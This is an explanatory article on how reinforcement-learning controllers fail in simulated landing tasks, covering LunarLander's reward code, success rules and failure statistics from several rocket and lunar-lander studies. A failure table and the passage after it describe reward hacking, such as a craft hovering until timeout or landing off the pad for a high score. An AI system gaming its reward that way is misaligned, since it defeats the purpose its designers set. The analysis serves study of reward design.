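# How reinforcement-learning controllers fail in simulated landing and control tasks

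## What does a learned lander control, and what counts as a failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. People usually use this method because controllers that must make a sequence of decisions are notoriously hard to design by hand, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Landing a spacecraft requires such a controller, and several simulation studies in 2025 and 2026 applied the method to rocket stages and planetary landers. The failures in these simulations are easier to see than to explain. A controller can finish training with a high score and still let the lander hit the ground too fast, tip over, or hover until the simulation runs out of time.

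Many newcomers first meet the problem in LunarLander, a two-dimensional benchmark that Oleg Klimov wrote for OpenAI Gym, a library of practice environments. The Farama Foundation now maintains it in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium*. LunarLander is a toy, but its public source code is short enough to read in an afternoon, so anyone can trace a failure to the line of code that allows it.

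### The craft and its controls

The craft is a hull on two sprung legs. It starts at the top centre of a world 20 units wide and about 13 high, and gravity pulls it down at 10 units per second squared. A random push at the start gives it a speed of up to about 4 units per second along each axis (calculated from the constants in the source file, *lunar_lander.py*). The ground is random terrain except for a flat pad in the middle, 4 units wide between two flags. The simulator advances in steps of a fiftieth of a second.

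At each step the controller receives eight numbers. The simulator rescales most of them, and the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists the factors that convert them back.

| Observed number | A reading of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position (0 at the pad's centre) | 10 units |
| Height (0 when the craft stands on the pad) | 6.67 units |
| Horizontal velocity | 5 units per second |
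| Vertical velocity | 7.5 units per second |
| Tilt | 1 radian, about 57° |
| Angular velocity (spin) | 2.5 radians per second |
| Left leg | touching the ground |
| Right leg | touching the ground |

At each step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second, the controller chooses one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left side engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right side engine. The craft therefore cannot brake and turn in the same step. A continuous version of the task allows it to do both at once and adds a throttle, which runs from 50% to 100% when the main engine is on.

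The main engine accelerates an upright craft at about 17.5 units per second squared on average, against gravity's 10, so full thrust leaves a net 7.5 for braking. Its thrust varies randomly from step to step, between half and one and a half times the average. A side engine delivers about a seventh of the main engine's thrust and mostly turns the craft, so the craft travels sideways by tilting and firing the main engine. These figures come from arithmetic on the file's constants. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026), which builds a reference trajectory for this lander, concludes that the craft should tilt only as far as its remaining horizontal velocity requires and be upright again before touchdown. The craft arrives tilted if the controller corrects its aim too late, and off target if the controller straightens it too early.

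### Episodes, returns and two ways of learning

The policy is the rule that turns the eight numbers into an action. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to a landing, a crash or the time limit. Gymnasium uses two commands to run an episode. One starts the episode, and the other carries out an action and returns the next observation and the reward.

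Towers and colleagues separate two ways in which an episode can stop. Termination depends on the state of the craft, such as whether it has crashed or come to rest. Truncation depends only on elapsed time, and in LunarLander it happens after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of flight. A learning algorithm should count all future rewards as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should estimate the rewards that would have followed. In their example, a racing car would crash just beyond the finish line, and the crash counts against the car only if the finish truncates the race instead of terminating it.

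An action taken high above the pad may decide the touchdown several seconds later, so the algorithm maximises the return and not the next reward alone. The return is a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, train a simulated rocket with γ = 0.995. At that value, a bonus of 100 points 300 steps ahead counts for about 22 points now, while a reward of one point per step that continued forever would count for 1/(1 − γ), or 200 points (both figures are calculated from γ). Several kinds of failure arise because a small, steady reward can compete with a large one at the end.

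Value-based methods learn to predict returns. The best known is the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action in a given state, meaning the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on. For LunarLander, the network outputs four values, one per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest. During training it occasionally takes a random action, because otherwise it would never test whether a neglected action is better than its current estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves its prediction towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Because each prediction is updated using another, an error in the value of a late state spreads back to earlier ones.

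Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. One network, the actor, outputs a probability for each action, and a second, the critic, estimates the return from the current state. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes with a fixed policy, then calculates how far the return after each action was above or below the critic's prediction. Santana uses the standard term for this difference, the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. PPO reuses each batch for several rounds of updates, which reduces the amount of simulation needed but risks changing the policy too much based on a few flights. To limit this risk, it clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Chowdhury and Joshi clip it to between 0.8 and 1.2, so if the old policy fired the main engine in some state with probability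 0.25 and the advantage was positive, there is no further gain from raising that probability above 0.30.

Most of the rocket work uses PPO or a related algorithm. In a companion paper, *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) describe an earlier three-dimensional task in which PPO landed 84 of 100 attempts, while DQN and a variant of it failed to learn effectively. This is weak evidence about the algorithms because it comes from one task with one reward function, which Chowdhury and Joshi also criticize.

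### The reward, line by line

LunarLander's reward starts from a score for the craft's current state, the potential. In the version 2 source file it reads:

Φ = −100·√(x² + y²) − 100·√(vₓ² + v_y²) − 100·|θ| + 10·(left leg) + 10·(right leg)

The first term is the distance from the pad, the second is the speed, and the third is the tilt in radians. A leg counts as 1 while it touches the ground and 0 otherwise, so a craft that bounces loses the points it gained on contact. All the inputs are the rescaled numbers that the controller receives, so the same speed counts differently depending on direction. Drifting sideways at one unit per second lowers the potential by 20 points, while moving straight down at that speed lowers it by only about 13 (calculated from the scale factors).

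At each step the craft receives the change in potential since the previous step, minus 0.3 if the main engine fired and minus 0.03 if a side engine did. The episode terminates if the hull touches the ground or the craft drifts out of the world sideways, and the code replaces that step's reward with −100. It also terminates if the physics engine registers the body as at rest, in which case the code replaces the reward with +100.

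The documentation long described this last rule incorrectly. The stable edition of the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* still describes the 100 points as an additional reward, while the newest edition describes them as replacing the step's reward, which agrees with the code. The difference matters in a hard crash because the hull loses most of its speed on impact. If the 100 points were added instead, the step's reward would also include a large gain in potential for having stopped.

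This table shows how the pieces combine in an example episode. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a recorded flight.

| Moment | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Legs | Potential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: height 1.41, velocity (0.30, −0.20) | −141.0 | −36.1 | 0 | 0 | −177.1 | |
| Position (0.30, 0.70), sinking at 0.40, tilt 0.10 | −76.2 | −40.0 | −10.0 | 0 | −126.2 | +50.9 |
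| Position (0.10, 0.05), sinking at 0.10, tilt 0.02 | −11.2 | −10.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −23.2 | +103.0 |
| At rest, 0.05 from the pad's centre | −5.0 | 0 | 0 | +20.0 | +15.0 | +38.2 |

The starting height alone accounts for −141. The three changes sum to 192.1, which is the last potential minus the first, 15.0 − (−177.1). This holds for any path between those two states and any number of steps, because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. A craft that swings away from the pad loses points on the way out and regains them on the way back.

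Using fuel reduces this total by 31.8 points if the main engine fires on 100 steps and the side engines on 60. (According to a comment in the file, its built-in, hand-written landing routine loses about 30 points to fuel.) The final +100 replaces the last step's usual reward, which would have been near zero because the craft was already still. The episode scores 192.1 − 31.8 + 100, or about 260.

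Chowdhury and Joshi point out the same cancellation in their own reward, which includes a term for horizontal distance closed. They caution that with a discount factor below 1, there as here, the sum no longer cancels exactly, so the learner maximises something slightly different from the printed score. A theorem that matters for repairing rewards states when a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but neither their term nor LunarLander's has quite the form it requires.

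Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant for research on multiple objectives, splits the score into four numbers: the landing reward or crash penalty, the change in potential, and two fuel penalties.

The version matters when comparing results. Version 1 added leg contact to the observations and the reward, and version 2 added a penalty for fuel use. Version 3, the current one, removed a source of non-determinism, widened the declared ranges of the observations, and made the optional wind restart in every episode instead of carrying over from the previous one. Its change log lists no change to the reward, so the formula above should hold for versions 2 and 3. Version 3 still has a known fault in the side thrusters, which matters when a craft begins to spin.

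### What the code leaves out

The file sets no limit on touchdown speed. It tests only whether the hull touches the ground, so a landing is too fast if the legs give way enough for the hull to hit. A designer has to find the highest safe speed by experiment or stay well below it. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* plans for a touchdown at 0.8 metres per second, which its appendix describes as below the highest speed the lander survives.

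The craft also doesn't have to land on the pad. It earns the +100 for coming to rest anywhere in the world, a rule stated explicitly in the newest documentation. If the flight from the table ended half a scaled unit from the centre, three real units beyond the nearer flag, on ground at the same height as the pad, its final potential would be −30 instead of +15. The episode would score about 215 (calculated, assuming the same fuel use), which is still above the documented threshold of 200 points for a solution.

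The code ends an episode when the horizontal reading reaches 1 in either direction, but it never tests the height. According to a comment beside the declared range of observations, an episode should end long before the craft reaches the limits of that range, but this is true only of the horizontal limits. A craft that keeps climbing loses potential but never receives the −100 penalty, and its episode runs until the time limit.

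The reward does not directly penalize spin, although the controller observes it, and it penalizes time only through the fuel used. The 200-point threshold partly compensates for this. If the landing in the table had needed 350 main-engine firings instead of 100, it would have scored about 185 and would not have counted as a solution, even with a soft, upright, accurate touchdown.

The code also doesn't report whether a landing succeeded. When an episode terminates, the code flags that it is over and returns an empty record of extra information, so only the sign of the last reward distinguishes a crash from a landing. Anyone who reports a success rate for LunarLander therefore has to choose a test. The two obvious tests, a final reward of +100 and a total reward of at least 200, give different results for the slow landing above.

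### Reward, success rule and purpose

A lander can be judged by three standards, and most disputes about failed landers come from confusing them. The reward function supplies the numbers that training maximises. The success rule determines afterwards whether an episode counts as a landing. The designer's purpose is what the designer wanted the craft to do, and it may exist only as a sentence in a paper.

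*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes the LunarLander task, in the appendix on its user study, as landing on the fixed pad "as quickly and smoothly as possible, avoiding excessive hovering or unstable movements". Nearly every part of this description is stricter than the code, which allows landings elsewhere, accounts for speed of travel only through fuel use, and has no term for smoothness beyond its penalties on velocity and tilt. The off-pad landing with 215 points meets the reward threshold and earns the final +100, but does not achieve the stated purpose of landing on the pad.

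In the rocket studies the success rule is explicit, which is a clear improvement, but no two rules need agree. *DreamLander* (2026), a study of a lander that starts 130 to 150 metres above the Moon, sets limits on the distance from the landing point, on the landing velocity and on one further quantity at the end of the flight. It describes these conditions as stricter than those of the Apollo missions. The two papers by Chowdhury and Joshi use the same pad, 16 simulator units in radius, and the same limit on horizontal speed, yet they judge touchdowns differently:

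| Condition at touchdown | Companion paper | Weather study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad centre | at most 16 units | at most 16 units |
| Downward speed | at most 0.15 units per frame | at most 0.20 units per frame |
| Horizontal speed | at most 0.25 units per frame | at most 0.25 units per frame |
| Tilt | at most 10° | no limit |

A rocket that settles gently in the middle of the pad while leaning at 50° fails the companion paper's test but passes the weather study's. The weather study's reward is stricter than its success rule because it still depends on tilt. A successful touchdown earns 40 points, plus up to 10 for softness, plus 5·(1 − θ/10°), where θ is the tilt. The last term is +5 for an upright rocket and −20 at 50°, so the leaning rocket earns 25 points fewer but still gets a positive bonus (calculated from the published formula).

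Chowdhury and Joshi state openly that they report tilt at touchdown as a description of quality, not as a condition for success. They switched off the in-flight tilt penalties because a rocket that starts more than 1,000 units from the pad has to lean to travel and brake. That argument is sound for flight, but it does not explain why the success rule should ignore tilt after touchdown, since a real stage leaning at 50° would fall over. They also warn against comparing headline success rates from different studies without checking the touchdown criteria, and their own two papers illustrate the problem.

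### The kinds of failure

With the three standards apart, the failures fall into six classes. LunarLander's code responds to each of them differently.

| Class | What happens | Response of LunarLander's code |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | The craft reaches the ground with more speed than it can absorb | −100 if the hull touches, otherwise nothing |
| Off target | It comes to rest away from the pad | +100, less the points for remaining distance |
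| Tilted or spinning | It arrives leaning or rotating, and may tip over | −100 if the hull touches; tilt lowers the potential, spin does not |
| Timeout | The step limit arrives with neither a landing nor a crash | No final payment |
| Out of bounds | It leaves the permitted region | −100 at the sides, no test at the top |
| Reward hacking | It earns a high return in a way that defeats the designer's purpose | None |

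An observer can recognise the first five classes from the end of the flight if the success rule measures the right quantities. Recognising reward hacking also requires comparing the return with the purpose of the task, because the final state may look harmless. Reward hacking also overlaps with the other classes. A craft that hovers until the clock runs out has timed out, and it has also hacked its reward if hovering yields a higher return than landing. If hovering yields a lower return, the more likely explanation is that the policy never learned to land.

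The classes overlap in ordinary crashes as well. A craft that comes in fast and leaning may tip because of its speed or hit hard because its thrust pointed sideways, and a single crash label hides which came first. The rocket studies address this by grading the crash. In both of Chowdhury and Joshi's papers, a failed touchdown loses 15 points, plus up to 15 more for downward speed, 5 for tilt, 8 for distance from the pad and 8 for horizontal speed, so the penalty partly reflects the cause. The worst possible crash therefore loses 51 points, while flying out of the workspace loses a flat 30 (arithmetic from the published formula). On the final step alone, a rocket heading for a very bad crash would get a smaller penalty by leaving. If it flew off sideways, the progress it forfeited would usually outweigh that advantage, but in the companion paper the workspace also has a ceiling, and climbing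 through it forfeits no horizontal progress.

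## How often do trained landers fail, and in which ways?

Two studies from 2026 sort trained landers' failures by kind. In their weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi flew a simulated rocket 100,000 times under one trained policy. *DreamLander* reports 200 flights of a simulated Moon lander. Most of the rocket's failures were gentle touchdowns beside the pad, while the Moon lander failed mostly by arriving too fast.

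### A hundred thousand rocket flights

Each rocket flight began 1,000 to 1,500 simulator units from the pad and 900 to 1,300 units up, with the rocket already falling. A single weather-severity number between 0 and 1 scaled the wind, turbulence, gusts, sensor noise, errors in thrust and drag, and the delay before a command took effect. About 15% of the flights had severity zero, which removed these disturbances but left ordinary air resistance. The policy received no wind measurements, so it could only correct for the wind's effects once they appeared.

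The rocket landed within the limits in 96,656 flights, touched down outside them in 3,237, and ran out of time in 107. It never left the workspace. This table groups the failed touchdowns by the limits they broke.

| Limits broken at touchdown | Flights | Share of failed touchdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the pad only | 2,677 | 82.7% |
| Missed the pad, too fast downward and sideways | 366 | 11.3% |
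| Missed the pad, too fast sideways | 69 | 2.1% |
| Missed the pad, too fast downward | 67 | 2.1% |
| Too fast downward only | 41 | 1.3% |
| Too fast downward and sideways | 17 | 0.5% |

Of all the failed touchdowns, 98.2% missed the pad, 15.2% came down too fast and 14.0% were moving sideways too fast. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a touchdown can fail in more than one way.

Of the 96,714 rockets that reached the pad, only 58 came down too fast (calculated from the table). This may be because the reward penalises any descent faster than a reference speed for the current height, but Chowdhury and Joshi trained no policy without that penalty. The 366 failures that broke all three limits look more like loss of control than poor aim. Far more rockets missed the pad but broke no other limit. We can't tell how far they missed by, because the published miss distances cover only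 successful landings.

All 263 flights that ran out of fuel failed, 232 by crashing and 31 by timing out. Successful flights used an average of 169 of the 1,000 units in the tank, which suggests that the flights that ran out had spent a long time trying to land, not that the fuel budget was tight.

Most of the failures came from the worst weather:

| Weather severity | Flights | Failed touchdowns | Timeouts | Success rate |
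|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 177 | 0 | 98.84% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 17,059 | 202 | 0 | 98.82% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 16,936 | 156 | 0 | 99.08% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 16,825 | 167 | 0 | 99.01% |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 17,097 | 628 | 2 | 96.32% |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | 16,865 | 1,907 | 105 | 88.07% |

The success rate stays near 99% up to a weather severity of 0.6, then drops to 84.93% between 0.9 and 1. The worst band contains 17% of the flights and 60% of the failures (calculated from the table). The overall success rate of 96.656% therefore depends on the mix of weather, and the same policy would have had a lower rate in a stormier mix.

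Success falls to 68.10% in the strongest winds, 84.95% in the strongest turbulence and 88.27% with the longest command delay, but their effects are hard to tell apart because the severity number raises all three together. Chowdhury and Joshi tried to separate them with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success vary with each factor while holding the others fixed. Wind speed had by far the strongest association, with the odds of success falling to about a quarter for each increase of one standard deviation. Turbulence no longer had a clear association. The regression also linked stronger gusts to slightly more successes. Gusts are unlikely to help a landing, so this result supports the paper's warning against reading the coefficients as causes.

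### Leaning landings and a narrow interval

Because the success rule ignores tilt, the most tilted of the 96,656 successes touched down leaning at 50.71°. The average successful landing leaned by only 4.9°, but the 95th percentile was 10.149°, so about 5% of the successes leaned by more than 10°. Under the companion paper's 10° limit, the weather study's success rate could have been no higher than about 91.8% (95% of 96.656%). Chowdhury and Joshi give no figure for upright landings because their summary statistics are not enough to calculate the exact number.

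Chowdhury and Joshi report a 95% confidence interval of 96.543% to 96.766% for the success rate. An interval this narrow can give a false impression of certainty, because it accounts only for chance in which 100,000 flights the simulator drew. Training starts from random network weights and explores at random, so a second run with the same code would produce a different policy, perhaps a worse one. Chowdhury and Joshi state that their interval does not cover this variation.

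Landing rates on LunarLander can vary widely between trainings of the same algorithm. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* reports results for ten policies trained separately with PPO on version 3 of the benchmark. Without wind, they landed in 98.8% of flights on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between trainings. With wind, they averaged 81.2% with a standard deviation of 26.3 points, and two of the ten never reached 90%. The DQN policies varied more than this even without wind, averaging 57.2% with a standard deviation of 30.5 points. The rocket policy may come from a much steadier training process, but one trained policy is not enough to tell.

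### Two hundred landings on the Moon

DreamLander learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the craft will respond, and trains its policy on flights that the model generates. The simulated craft has a mass of 15,000 kg and engines based on those of the Apollo lander. To succeed, it must land within 2 metres of the target at a total speed, including sideways motion, of no more than 0.3 metres per second.

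The evaluation consisted of 100 flights to a target at the origin of the map and 100 to a target 10 metres away along one axis and 5 metres along the other.

| Outcome | Target at the origin | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Landed within the limits | 92 | 81 |
| Too fast, but on target | 2 | 12 |
| Off target, but slow enough | 1 | 0 |
| Off target and too fast, or crashed outright | 5 | 7 |

*DreamLander* reports 92 landings and 8 crashes in the flights to the origin, but then states an inconsistent success rate of 98%. Counting the three flights that broke only one limit as landings would raise the rate only to 95%. The breakdown of the misses agrees with 92 landings, so 92% is the figure to use.

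Several of the misses were mild. The twelve fast touchdowns at the moved target exceeded the speed limit by between 0.01 and 1.24 metres per second, and *DreamLander* attributes them mainly to sideways speed. Downward speed also contributed, since it was as much as 0.91 metres per second above the limit. In the two fast touchdowns at the origin, only the sideways speed was too high.

*DreamLander* attributes the extra failures at the moved target to uneven ground. The craft tends to hover low and then slide across to the target, so it can hit a rise in the terrain before it gets there. This is plausible, but no flights over flat ground test it. Moving the target also let the craft start farther from the target, up to 30 metres along one axis, because it still started within 20 metres of the origin along each axis. If the target stayed at the origin throughout training, as the description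 implies, the policy had never trained on offsets that large.

The sample size of 100 flights also limits the comparison. A fall from 92 to 81 is compatible with a true difference of about 2 to 20 points (a 95% interval, calculated from the counts). Rare failures may not appear at all. If a craft timed out as rarely as the rocket, about once in 930 flights, a sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing no timeouts.

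### When flight differs from training

Moving the target is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies such shifts by what changes. Sensor noise changes what the controller observes in a given state, while wind or a failing engine changes what happens after a given action. The taxonomy also covers changes to the reward.

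*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) added random noise to PPO's observations or actions on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when PPO had been trained without noise. Noise in the observations lowered returns more than noise in the actions, but the same amount of noise may not be an equally severe disturbance in both.

The rocket's policy trained on the full range of weather severities, with the worst weather arriving by the middle of each stage, so its losses in bad weather are not an effect of distribution shift. The fall to 88.07% shows how much harder the task becomes in bad weather, even for a policy that has practised in it. A policy trained only in calm air would probably do worse.

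The early work on LunarLander tested several shifts in turn. Gadgil, Xin and Xu (2020), in *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning*, extended a class project that Xin, Gadgil and Xu (2019) had written up under the same title. They trained a DQN and a simpler learner, Sarsa, which kept its value estimates in a table over a coarse grid of states. They then flew both with three kinds of disturbance:

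- **Sensor noise:** an error in the horizontal position, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the rescaled reading, or an eighth of the pad's width.
- **Random force:** a push on the craft at every step, ranging from less than the engines could counter to much more.
- **Engine failure:** a one-in-five chance that a command to fire an engine did nothing.

Sensor noise does the most damage near the centre line, where a small error can make the craft appear to be on the wrong side of the pad. When the craft is 0.05 to the right, the reading puts it on the left about 16% of the time, and the controller then steers away from the pad. Random forces made little difference as long as the engines could counter them. With failing engines, the original policies still averaged more than 100 points, compared with more than 200 for the DQN and 170 for Sarsa on the normal task.

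Retraining under a disturbance did not reliably help. The retrained DQN beat the original when engines failed but did worse with sensor noise, and retrained Sarsa did worse in both cases. The best Sarsa controller under noise kept its original values and averaged them over the positions that could have produced the noisy reading.

Gadgil and colleagues concluded that both methods were robust, but their measurements are not enough to support that conclusion. They reported average rewards and did not count landings. An average of 100 points could mean that every flight landed but burned a lot of fuel, or that half the flights landed for 260 points and the other half crashed for −60.

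*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* reports a more recent test that does count landings. Its method trains a policy without the usual reward, scoring each action by how far it moves the craft's velocities towards planned values. Ten policies trained this way in still air landed in practically every flight in still air, but in only 72.5% of flights in wind.

Distribution shift explains only part of this drop, because wind also makes the task harder. Policies trained in wind with the same method landed in 84.6% of flights. On that comparison, about 15 of the 27.5 lost points come from the harder task and about 12 from the policies' unfamiliarity with wind (calculated from the averages). Most of the unsuccessful flights in unfamiliar wind reached the time limit before the craft touched the ground. When it did touch down, its touchdown was still soft: the typical speed at first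 contact was 0.63 metres per second, compared with 0.65 in still air. PPO had no equivalent test, so its loss from unfamiliar wind is unknown.

Random testing can also miss weaknesses within the range of conditions that training covered. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) simulated a lunar lander as a point mass, without modelling its attitude. They disturbed it with outside forces, misdirected thrust and reduced engine efficiency, and ran 100 simulations per condition. A policy trained without disturbances lost precision as soon as any appeared, while one trained with random disturbances performed better in most conditions.

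Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then trained a second program to choose the disturbances, under the same limits and with only gradual changes. It found sequences that seriously degraded the policy trained on random disturbances. They conclude that tests based only on random sampling may overestimate how resilient a controller is. They call their results preliminary and present them in charts. If the finding holds, it also applies to the rocket study, where the weather was entirely random.

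### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The success rates of 99.98%, 96.7%, 92% and 81% are not directly comparable, because changing the success rule can move a rate by more than the gaps between some of them, even when the flights are the same. Adding a 10° tilt limit would lower the rocket's 96.7% to 91.8% or less. Relaxing DreamLander's speed limit to 2 metres per second, which its introduction gives as a typical approach speed for powered landings, would raise its result at the moved target from 81 to at least 93 landings (calculated from the reported speeds).

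It is also impossible to say which speed limit requires the softer touchdown, because the weather study's rocket simulator doesn't define its length unit in metres. DreamLander's limit of 0.3 metres per second is the speed an object reaches by falling less than 3 centimetres on the Moon. The weather study allows the downward speed reached by falling 2.9 simulator units (both distances are calculated from the simulated gravity).

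Even two papers by the same authors are hard to compare. The 99.98% comes from the companion paper by Chowdhury and Joshi, which has the same pad but no weather. In all 20 of its failures in 100,000 flights, the lander missed the pad. The weather study's policy failed in 177 of 15,218 calm flights, about 58 times as often (calculated from the counts), despite a looser limit on downward speed and no limit on tilt. Training for storms may have made the policy worse in calm air. But the weather simulator also includes air resistance in calm conditions, and the two training schedules differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

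The companion paper also retests the older PPO policy, which had landed 84 of 100 attempts, and reports a success rate of 68.31% over 100,000 attempts. The small original sample does not easily explain the difference, since the calculated 95% interval for its true success rate is about 76% to 90%. The starting positions might explain it, but the companion paper describes them inconsistently. In one passage the older policy starts almost above the pad, while another attributes its failures to the long approach.

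The older policy's touchdown speeds are also hard to reconcile with its 68.31%. They averaged 0.190 units per frame, with a standard deviation of 0.045, although the companion paper's limit is 0.15. With that average and spread, at most about 56% of touchdowns could have met the limit (by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape). Either the 68.31% reflects a looser limit or the speed figures leave out some of the policy's flights.

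Ranking methods fairly requires the same simulator, success rule and set of flights for all of them, and several training runs of each. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* meets these conditions for LunarLander. It tested every method on identical terrain, pushes and wind, and trained each one ten times. Its finding that PPO lands more often than DQN is therefore a fair comparison, but only for that craft and those training settings.

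## Why does a lander come down too fast?

A lander comes down too fast when it starts braking with too little height left. Its engine has to cancel gravity before it can slow the craft, so the net deceleration *a* is the thrust *T* divided by the mass *m*, minus gravity *g*. From a downward speed *v*, stopping takes a distance of

d = v² / (2a), where a = T/m − g

Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, because the craft takes twice as long to stop and moves twice as fast on average while stopping.

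In *DreamLander*, for example, the main engine delivers up to 43,000 newtons and the craft has a mass of 15,000 kg, so full thrust produces an acceleration of 2.87 m/s². Lunar gravity cancels 1.62 m/s² of that, leaving about 1.25 m/s² to slow the descent. Stopping from 10 m/s therefore takes about 8 seconds and 40 metres. This table, calculated from the same figures, shows what happens if an upright craft falling at that speed starts its full-thrust burn late.

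| Height when full thrust begins | Speed at the ground |
|---|---|
| 40.1 m | 0 |
| 39 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 35 m | 3.6 m/s |
| 30 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 20 m | 7.1 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of how far below the right height the burn starts, so even a small delay can make the landing too fast. To meet DreamLander's limit of 0.3 metres per second, the burn would have to begin within 4 centimetres of the right height. The falling craft covers that distance in about four thousandths of a second, but the controller acts only ten times a second. It therefore has to start braking earlier, at less than full thrust, and keep the remaining thrust for corrections.

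Waiting also increases the speed the craft has to lose. If DreamLander's craft started 140 metres up, falling at 5 metres per second, it could wait just under six seconds before firing its engine. It would then be 83 metres up, falling at 14 metres per second, and would need full thrust all the way to the ground. Both this craft and LunarLander's gain speed in free fall faster than they can lose it under full thrust (1.62 against 1.25 m/s² in DreamLander, and 10 against an average of 7.5 units per second squared in LunarLander).

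### Why late braking is hard to unlearn

In a late-braking crash, the mistake comes long before the penalty. The craft that starts its burn at 30 metres fires its engine correctly for the last four seconds, or 40 decisions, but still crashes because of its earlier decisions to keep the engine off. Until the critic's value estimates distinguish those mistakes from the correct firings, training may make both less probable.

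Discounting explains only part of the difficulty. In the weather study by Chowdhury and Joshi, successful flights lasted 26 seconds on average, or about 520 decisions. With their discount factor of 0.995, a crash penalty at the end of such a flight counts for 7% of its full value when the flight starts. Braking from 300 units up at the rate the rocket's designers planned takes about 92 decisions, so the penalty still counts for 63% when braking begins (calculated from the published constants).

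PPO's advantage calculation reduces the signal much more. Chowdhury and Joshi use generalised advantage estimation, a standard method that adds up the critic's later prediction errors. The weight of each error falls by a factor of 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.945, for every decision of delay. After 92 decisions the weight is only 0.6%, so an unexpected crash has almost no direct effect on the decision to start braking. The information has to reach that decision through the critic's predictions instead. The critic first learns that high speed just above the ground predicts a crash, then that high speed a little higher up does, and so on up to the height where braking should have begun.

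*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2018), an early study of landing by reinforcement learning, dealt with the delay by using separate discount rates for the final reward and the shaping rewards. It used PPO to train a simulated Mars lander and reports that the separate rates significantly improved training. This is probably because one rate suits the two kinds of reward poorly. Over 100 steps, a reward keeps 61% of its value at a rate of 0.995 but only 0.6% at 0.95 (illustrative rates), so a rate low enough to isolate an action's immediate effect would nearly erase the reward for landing. The study's definition of a soft landing allowed any speed below 2 metres per second, nearly seven times DreamLander's limit.

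Randomness makes the cause of a fast descent harder to find. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* points out that a learner must work out whether a change in its total reward came from one action, many actions together, or noise. In LunarLander, the thrust varies from step to step, so two flights with identical commands can reach the ground at different speeds.

### How noise and delay use up the margin

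Even a policy that has learned when to brake acts on imperfect information. DreamLander's height sensor has an average noise of 8 centimetres, twice the 4-centimetre tolerance for a last-moment burn. In the rocket study, a command can take up to two frames, each a sixtieth of a second, to reach the engine, which may then need a few more to build up thrust.

Suppose the rocket is falling at 2 units per frame and its controller commands full thrust at the last possible moment. A two-frame delay would make it touch down at about 0.40 units per frame, twice the limit (calculated from the simulator's thrust and gravity, without air resistance). A policy could allow for a constant delay by braking earlier, but here the delay changes from flight to flight and the observations don't include it.

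The recorded flights give only weak evidence that delay by itself caused many failures. The success rate was 97.76% without delay and 94.73% with a one-frame delay, but flights with longer delays also had worse weather. After controlling for the weather measures, the odds of success were only 3% lower for each standard deviation of delay, and the confidence interval extended to no effect. In addition, the lander missed the pad in most of the failures, which a late vertical burn does not explain.

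### Speed against the other aims of the reward

LunarLander's reward penalises speed, but it hardly distinguishes a gentle landing from a rough one that the craft survives. A craft that lands regains the points it lost for speed, but one that crashes does not, because the crash penalty of −100 replaces the reward for that step. The speed penalty is about 13 points for each unit per second of descent and 20 for sideways motion. A craft falling at 5 units per second just before its hull hits the ground therefore loses about 67 points for speed in addition to the 100 (calculated from the reward formula).

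The fuel penalty favours a faster descent. To hold a steady speed, the main engine has to fire on about 57% of steps, which loses about 8.6 points per second. Descending from the starting height at 1 unit per second would lose about 80 points to fuel, and descending twice as fast would lose half that (all figures here are calculated). Only the crash penalty keeps the fuel penalty from favouring even faster touchdowns.

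Measured touchdown speeds partly fit the fuel-cost explanation. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* compares PPO with the paper's own policies, which learn from planned velocities instead of the reward. In still air, the median speed at first contact was 0.98 metres per second for PPO and 0.65 for the paper's policies. In wind, PPO was slower, at 0.56 compared with 0.74, so the fuel cost can't be the only influence on touchdown speed.

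*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives the change in speed its own weight in the reward function, alongside weights for progress towards the pad, uprightness and leg contact. A negative weight rewards slowing down, so a designer who made it positive by mistake would reward the craft for speeding up.

### A speed limit that falls with height

The usual remedy turns the stopping formula around. The designer chooses a deceleration that the craft can comfortably achieve and calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop in the remaining height *h*:

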